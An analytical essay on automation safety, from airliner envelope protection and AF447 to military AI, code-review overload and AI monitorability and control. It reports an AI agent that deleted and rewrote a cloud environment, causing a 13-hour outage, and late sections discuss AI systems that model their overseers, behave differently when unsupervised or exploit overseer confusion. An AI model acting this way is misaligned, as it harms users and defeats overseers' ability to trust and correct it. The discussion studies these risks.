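The industry totals have also improved. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million. It left out the crash of a Boeing 787 in June, which killed 260 people, because investigators hadn't yet classified it. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) covers more kinds of aircraft and includes less serious accidents. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives its figures as 1.32 accidents per million flights, eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths. None of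 the accidents was a loss of control in flight.

This is a large change from the figures that worried Oliver and colleagues, who cited an IATA count of 37 fatal loss-of-control accidents between 2010 and 2014, an average of 7.4 a year. If that average still held, the chance of a year with none would be e^(−7.4), or less than one in a thousand. Loss of control has almost certainly become rarer, even as automated aircraft have made up more of the fleet, though one good year doesn't prove that the problem has gone.

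### What else changed along with the automation

Airbus presents the generation figures as evidence for its technology, and it has an interest in doing so because it built the first generation 4 airliner. But newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, and Airbus' *Hull Losses* itself gives part of the credit to regulation, safety culture and better training.

Airlines differ greatly in safety, and the ones that can afford new aircraft may also train their pilots better. IATA's 2025 accident rates were 0.72 per million flights for its member airlines and 3.09 for other airlines (In Travel Report, 2026). That is a ratio of about 4.3, larger than the ratio between aircraft generations 3 and 4 for fatal accidents of all kinds. So the difference between the generations could, in principle, come entirely from which airlines fly them.

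The figure for loss of control is harder to explain away. A rate that is 91% lower is lower by a factor of about 11. Even if only IATA members flew generation 4 and only other airlines flew generation 3, which is far from true, a ratio of 4.3 between the two groups' loss-of-control rates would leave a factor of about 2.6 unexplained. This is only a rough check, because the true ratio between airlines may be greater for loss of control than for accidents in general. Still, it suggests that envelope protection has prevented some crashes.

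More reliable engines probably explain less, because although an engine failure can lead to a loss of control, Airbus excludes accidents from this category if their main cause was a failed system or component. The same rule can also exclude crashes that automation caused. If a bad sensor makes the software push the nose down, one analyst might record a system failure and another a loss of control.

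The comparison is between two generations of highly automated aircraft. Generation 3 includes the Boeing 737s in which Sarter and Woods found many surprises. Generation 4 differs mainly in having envelope protection. Dekker and Woods use envelope protection as an example of strong automation, and here its strength seems to have saved lives.

A fairer test would compare the two generations within the same airline, on similar routes and with similarly trained crews. It would also record whether the automation was working, had disconnected or was acting on false data. Without that information, we can't work out from the fleet record how often pilots lose control because of automation. But the record does make it very unlikely that airliners crash more often simply because they are more automated.

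### Automation and terrain in small aircraft

Private pilots get less training and supervision than airline pilots, so the balance of automation's benefits and risks may differ for them. In November 2026 the US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee warned private pilots against relying too heavily on automation. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports the committee's estimate that about 40 light aircraft a year fly into the ground, water or an obstacle while under control, and that about half of these accidents are fatal.

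The committee thinks autopilots and a lack of hand-flying practice contribute to some accidents. An autopilot may hold heading and altitude while ice builds up or the fuel becomes unbalanced, and the pilot sees no sign of trouble. Some autopilots for light aircraft can't compare the aircraft's position with the terrain ahead, so they can fly it into a hill.

But according to the same briefing, better cockpit technology has reduced such accidents overall, and Walsh's article gives no number for those that involved an autopilot. Other causes seem at least as important. In one study of 41 accidents, 11 happened after pilots navigating by sight continued into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 were fatal, and six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. The advice to practise flying by hand is sensible, but the published figures don't show that automation has made private flying more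 dangerous.

### Missiles, markets and cars

Outside aviation, good figures are harder to find, and the best-known failures are again individual cases. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

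*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the Patriot as a case of people following a machine's incorrect directions. It contrasts the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of AEGIS, a combat system for warships, where the Navy favoured human judgement. That approach didn't guarantee safety either. In 1988 the crew of an AEGIS cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. Both crews were short of time. A rule to trust the machine less would have helped the Patriot crew, who trusted a wrong identification, but not the *Vincennes* crew, who misread correct data.

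The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, comes closer to supporting the speed view. In late July, the firm began installing new trading software on its eight servers, but a technician missed one, which kept its old code. On 1 August, the firm's system sent more than four million orders into the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 per second.

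At that rate, an operator who took six seconds to stop the system would have lost the firm about $1 million. Staff took 45 minutes because they didn't know what was wrong. While trying to fix it, they removed the new software from the servers where it was working, which spread the fault. Each minute of confusion was extremely expensive because the system traded so fast, but faster reflexes would have saved very little. Knight's staff needed a clear warning and a quick way to halt all trading.

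Drivers of partly automated cars may not be paying attention. Kahn and colleagues report that the US road safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Like Gawron's list, this evidence doesn't include the crashes the system prevented. But it shows that many drivers couldn't be relied on to supervise, and the regulator concluded that Autopilot's design did too little to keep them engaged.

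Waymo's driverless taxis avoid this problem by having no driver. In November 2026 Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. As with Airbus, the company is measuring its own product, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its cars' roads and conditions. But the difference is large, and this time the figures include the miles driven without incident.

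Removing the driver also removes the person who could correct the car's mistakes. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a closed construction area. One tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, but continued to operate on city streets. A human driver would probably have understood what the patrol was doing. The officers could see the problem but had no effective way to direct the car, so this was a failure of directability even though there was no operator to take over.

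### How blame affects the evidence

All of these conclusions depend on how investigators describe accidents, and it is easy to blame whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares operators to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. Operators protect the technology and the company behind it in a similar way, because they take the blame for failures they could do little to control.

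Elish's main example besides Air France 447 is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission recognized the wider problems, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

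Sometimes the operators have made no mistake. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches, because a faulty accounting system showed that money was missing. The organization found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong. A researcher who had classified those cases as staff dishonesty would have got the cause wrong in every case.

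Readers of the BEA's report on flight 447 can blame either the pilots or the companies, depending on which of its two lists they rely on. The first list gives, in order, the six events that led to the crash, and five of them concern what the pilots did or failed to do. The second gives the factors that explain those events, and most of these concern training, cockpit displays and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

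The French courts have disagreed too. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial. In 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made some errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

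According to Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), Airbus should have provided a message that explained the failure within seconds, introduced a stall recovery procedure, treated speed sensor failure as more serious and warned airlines about it sooner. The court also faulted Air France for training its pilots inadequately and making too little use of reports from crews who had experienced the same problem. It rejected the argument that the pilots alone had caused the crash.

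AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", and notes that both had blamed pilot error. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), a statement by the French airline pilots' union, welcomed the decision. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announced that the company would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases.

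The court that acquitted the companies and the court that convicted them had the same flight recorder data. They disagreed about the legal question of how certain the link between the companies' faults and the deaths had to be, so the conviction is weak evidence about how much each cause contributed. The appeal court may be right that a clear message would have helped, but nobody can be sure, because this crew also failed to respond to a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds.

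Elish's idea is a good reason to distrust the phrase "human error", but it has limits as a general claim about accidents. Elish analyses a few famous cases and their press coverage, which can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Flight 447 also fits the idea only partly, because the pilots had full use of the flight controls and lacked understanding more than control. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and play down operators' errors. The NTSB complained that Ethiopia's report on the 737 MAX included too little about the crew, and other pilots learn less from a report that leaves out the crew's mistakes.

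Asking what other operators did in the same situation can reduce the influence of blame. If most of them coped, the individual's training or judgement deserves more attention, but if many made the same mistake, the design or the training probably makes it more likely. The BEA found that crews on earlier flights had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed. The two copilots' failure to use it was therefore not unusual, and Airbus and Air France could have learned this before June 2009. Their long climb into a stall is harder to attribute to the system alone, since the earlier crews landed safely.

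## Whether these models apply to AI systems

An autothrottle controls engine power and MCAS moved a stabilizer, so investigators could list what each machine was able to do. The most capable AI systems can write and run software, search the internet and work with other AI systems, sometimes all in one task. Writers on AI still use explanations developed for older machines. Military writers mostly use the speed view, and writers on AI safety, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, often use the idea of the unprepared operator.

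### The military case for speed

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) sets out the usual argument for using AI in war before disputing it. According to this argument, an army with AI could combine reports from many sensors and choose a response before its opponent has understood the situation. Rivals have access to similar technology, so an army that declines to use it may fall behind. The argument is strongest for defence against weapons that arrive before an operator could respond, since only an automatic defence can stop those.

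Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, objects that armies need good decisions and good timing as well as speed, and that an army that hurries may miss the moment when its enemy is most vulnerable. People who talk of outpacing the enemy's loop also tend to assume that the enemy thinks as they do. A large force contains many people working at different speeds, so pressure to act quickly can spread one unit's mistaken observation into everyone else's plans.

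Some of Daniels's technical doubts, such as those about image recognition, are five years old and less convincing now. The concern about escalation is less dated. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND, which found that decisions at machine speed could make a crisis escalate faster, and that machines struggled to respond to signals of restraint as people might. A wargame can show how this might happen, but not how likely it is.

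### Johnson on orientation

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI can't supply the most important part of Boyd's loop. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but commanders face new situations and opponents who react to what they do, and must also interpret their superiors' intentions, the law and the ethics of using force. Johnson thinks automation helps when information is good and the judgements are fairly predictable, but in a military crisis often neither is true.

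Johnson concludes that automation makes human judgement more important. Small battlefield decisions can have large consequences, so restricting AI to them may not limit the risk as governments might hope. If software picks a target on the wrong side of a border, for example, political leaders may face an international crisis that none of them chose.

Johnson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to explain why such problems are hard to contain. In a complex system, people on the spot are usually best placed to deal with surprises. In a tightly coupled system, where one event quickly triggers the next, there may be time only for centrally planned responses. A network of fast military AI systems would be both complex and tightly coupled, so neither local control nor central planning would suit it.

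The claim that machines can't orient themselves is harder to defend now than when Johnson published it in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes current systems as increasingly capable of difficult, open-ended tasks. Such tasks require a system to interpret unfamiliar situations, though it might still do this poorly when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

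The argument about consequences applies even if machines perform well. An excellent tactical AI could win a skirmish that its government would have preferred to avoid. But Johnson's conclusion is not very reassuring, because people can become more necessary while having less time to intervene.

### From a loop to "Predict-Act"

In *Untying the OODA Loop*, published on 9 November, White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that armed forces are already replacing the loop, often without noticing. White describes three stages:

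- **Recognize, decide, act.** Software merges observing and orienting. The F-35 fighter, for instance, combines radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor.
- **Anticipate, decide, act.** Software forecasts what the enemy may do. In Ukraine, groups of drones reassign roles among themselves in anticipation of jamming.
- **Predict, act.** Software calculates a single prediction with a confidence score, and acts automatically if the score passes a threshold.

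At the last stage, people decide beforehand when the machine may act, but no longer decide whether it does. This corresponds to level 7 or above on the ten-level scale of automation. White's examples include the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which predict where an incoming weapon will be and fire at it.

These examples make the change look more complete than it is. Predicting what a government intends is much harder than predicting the path of a rocket, which is mostly physics. The F-35's display improves what the pilot observes, but a pilot can still misunderstand a clear picture, so the software hasn't taken over orientation in Boyd's sense.

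White's main fear is that such systems will act on predictions without understanding them. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, competing trading programs erased roughly a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. If two nuclear powers had similar systems, one side's false prediction could trigger a strike, and the other side's system could retaliate before any leader knew there was a crisis.

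White wants commanders to demand near-certainty in a confusing crisis and accept less when defending against fast attacks. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, L the loss from ignoring a correct prediction, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is better if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

The threshold is 0.99 if a mistaken strike would be 99 times as bad as a missed opportunity, but only 0.1 if failing to stop a missile would be nine times as bad as firing at nothing.

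This works only if the confidence score is a reliable probability. In a new war, a model trained on past ones may be right far less than 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. The commander also has to choose the threshold before knowing what the situation will be, so setting limits in advance doesn't remove the weakness of the literal-minded machine.

White also recommends making restraint the default response to uncertainty and holding surprise exercises in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. These exercises resemble what Bainbridge proposed for industrial plants and would test whether staff could still do the job themselves.

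### The autopilot problem in AI safety

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on a human overseer. For example, the AI might only answer questions or recommend actions, and a person would decide what to do. Writers on AI safety objected early on, for much the same reasons as Bainbridge, that autopilots, satellite navigation and automated trading already depend on people to monitor them, and that those people often do it badly. By this reasoning, an overseer might be more alert with a system that fails one time in ten than with one that fails one time in a million.

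Lost skill matters less once a machine can handle everything that a well-trained person could, because even someone who had kept the skill couldn't help. The risk is greatest before then, while the machine is good enough to make people careless but still needs them to take over when it fails.

Some direct evidence now comes from three randomised trials described in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). People worked on fractions or reading comprehension with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. In the fractions task, people who lost the assistant then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. Those who lost the assistant also gave up more often. Another study the paper cites linked endoscopists' continuous use of AI to a fall in how often they detected adenomas, growths that can become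 cancerous.

As in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, people in the trials did worse soon after losing help they had come to rely on. The trials can't show the effects of ten years of reliance, and solving fractions isn't the same as supervising a machine. Even so, they support the unpreparedness view for AI users better than a comparison with pilots could.

One possible remedy comes from airport security, where some X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags. This keeps screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. An organisation could similarly test the people who check AI output by planting known mistakes and removing any they overlook.

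### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues think that discussions of AI often leave control undefined. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for instance, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

The definition separates whoever sets the goal from the system they use to achieve it. For example, a delivery company sets the goal of delivering parcels on time, and its system includes trucks and drivers, who have goals of their own. Under this definition, being in control has four requirements, which can also be used to analyse the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

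| Requirement | How it can fail | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals, and changing them when necessary | People can't agree on a goal, or cling to one that no longer makes sense | Mostly intact: after stopping MCAS, the crew turned to restoring the trim |
| A working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | Information is wrong, a decision comes late, or an action has no effect | A sensor gave false readings, and the first officer couldn't get the manual trim to work |
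| Enough variety of response to cope with events | The system lacks the necessary capacity, or has it but doesn't use it | The switches that stopped MCAS also disconnected the electric trim |
| Aligned goals among the system's parts | One part works against another, or against the whole | MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it |

Boyd's OODA loop corresponds roughly to the control loop in the table. It includes action, but it has no step for checking whether the action is strong enough or whether another part of the system is undoing it, which were the questions that mattered most on flight 302.

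The requirement for variety comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in practice. Before the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, their aircraft had enough intrinsic variety to restore the original trim, but its effective variety was too small because the captain released the thumb switches early. A designer could have closed that gap by showing him how much more trim he needed.

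The framework is more useful for raising questions than for choosing between answers. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the four requirements overlap. They note that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 could count as too little variety, because a rubber seal couldn't cope with the cold, or as misaligned goals, because pressure to launch often conflicted with safety. They also treat Air France 447 as a case of failed sensing, although the speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. An investigator still needs measurements, such as how fast each side could move the stabilizer, to find out which failure mattered most.

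### Losing control when nobody gains it

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, whereas many accounts of AI risk describe a transfer of control from people to AI systems. They argue that disruption is enough. For example, courts may be unable to check all the fake evidence generated by AI, and scientific journals can receive more poor submissions than their reviewers can read. In both cases AI creates more problems than the institution can handle, even if the software has no goals concerning courts or journals.

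The cockpit record fits well with the idea that operators can lose control without anything else gaining power. The crew of Air France 447 lost control after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew at Amsterdam lost control after the autothrottle cut thrust. The idea is also a reply to people who dismiss loss of control because they don't expect AI to seek power.

The definition's drawback is its breadth. A strike or a snowstorm can also stop a delivery company from achieving its goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses of control have long existed. An overwhelmed court is a real problem, but we can learn little from it about whether operators can stop a particular AI system or whether humanity could lose control permanently.

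### Code that outpaces its reviewers

Software development can test the speed view because AI can write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for output to double within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

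At the company studied by He and colleagues, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 between early 2025 and April 2026. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But the total volume of changes grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many changes to check.

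| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards. These percentages imply that people commented on 39 of the 100 and roughly 65 of the 310, so the total amount of detailed reviewing increased. But the number of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

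The reversal figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which we might expect if tempo alone determined control. But He and colleagues warn that the figures miss many defects and provide little information about how easy the code will be to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught most of the errors, or people may not have found them yet.

The company could also let a pull request wait until someone had read it. The MAX pilots had no such option, because MCAS could start again after five seconds whether or not they were ready. A management target created the pressure to keep up. Bradshaw and colleagues had warned that organisations use better machines to demand faster work, and the company kept pace largely by having machines do the checking too.

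Other organisations show a similar but milder pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 of them, mostly AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. Some of that decline may be harmless if the code has become cleaner or more routine.

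### Seeing what an AI system is doing

The nearest equivalent of observability for AI is monitorability. UK AISI defines this as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

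Poor observability in a cockpit is often a display problem. The computers on the 737 MAX had the information that MCAS was trimming, so Boeing could have added a light to indicate this. Developers can't add a similar light for the reasons behind an AI system's decision, because they don't yet know how to read those reasons reliably from its internal calculations.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often use one AI system to watch another. This helps with tempo, since the monitor can read as fast as the other system writes. But the monitor is also automation, and someone has to notice when it fails, as the plant operators Bainbridge described had to notice a broken alarm.

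### When the system can model its overseer

MCAS had no information about what the pilots knew or expected. It responded to a high angle-of-attack reading the same way whether or not anyone was paying attention. Blaha proposed building models of the operator into machines so that the machines could help, but a general-purpose AI trained on human writing can form expectations about its overseer even if nobody designed it to.

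If a system completes n tasks without a violation, its true violation rate is probably below about 3/n, by the same reasoning as for accident-free flights. After 3,000 clean tasks, that limit would be one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way when it is unsupervised. That was a safe assumption for MCAS, but if an AI system's behaviour depends on whether it expects scrutiny, 3,000 supervised tasks provide little evidence of how it behaves without supervision.

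The objection that an autopilot gains nothing from its pilot's confusion also depends on intent. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI system as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. If such a system had a goal that its overseer would block, the overseer's confusion could help it succeed. Boyd's advice about opponents, which makes little sense for an autothrottle, would then apply.

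The ability to predict an overseer doesn't by itself create a conflict, though. A system could use the same ability to explain a decision clearly or to give a warning when the overseer has time to respond. Finding out whether a particular system's goals conflict with its overseer's requires testing that system, since this can't be inferred from the OODA loop or the accident record.

### Where the comparison misleads

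Chin and colleagues chose a broad definition partly because engineering ideas of control suit a nuclear power plant but not everything that people want to control. Comparisons with the cockpit can mislead for the same reason.

Envelope protection is possible because engineers know the speeds and angles at which an airliner can fly safely. General-purpose AI has no equivalent envelope, because whether an action is safe depends on the task. Deleting files may be routine in one folder and disastrous in another. Chin and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an AI agent deleted and rewrote an Amazon cloud environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Developers should restrict what an agent has permission to change, but the agent must still judge which of the permitted changes are sensible.

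Airline pilots also hold licences, practise emergencies in simulators and normally fly with a second pilot. Almost anyone can supervise an AI agent, often while doing something else. The reassuring results from licensed nuclear crews may therefore be weak evidence about AI users, who are more like drivers of partly automated cars.

Taking over from an AI agent also differs from taking over from an autopilot. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot still has to fly the aircraft, but the controls are familiar. Someone who stops an AI agent after a week of programming may have to read thousands of lines of unfamiliar code before they can continue. An organisation may also no longer employ enough people to do the work. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It reduced its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too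 far and began hiring again.

The comparison with aircraft is too pessimistic in one respect, because most AI agents can pause while somebody reads the logs, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying while the crew works out what is wrong. Lessons from the cockpit about time and authority should apply most directly to the exceptions, such as missile defences and trading programs, where waiting can itself be disastrous.
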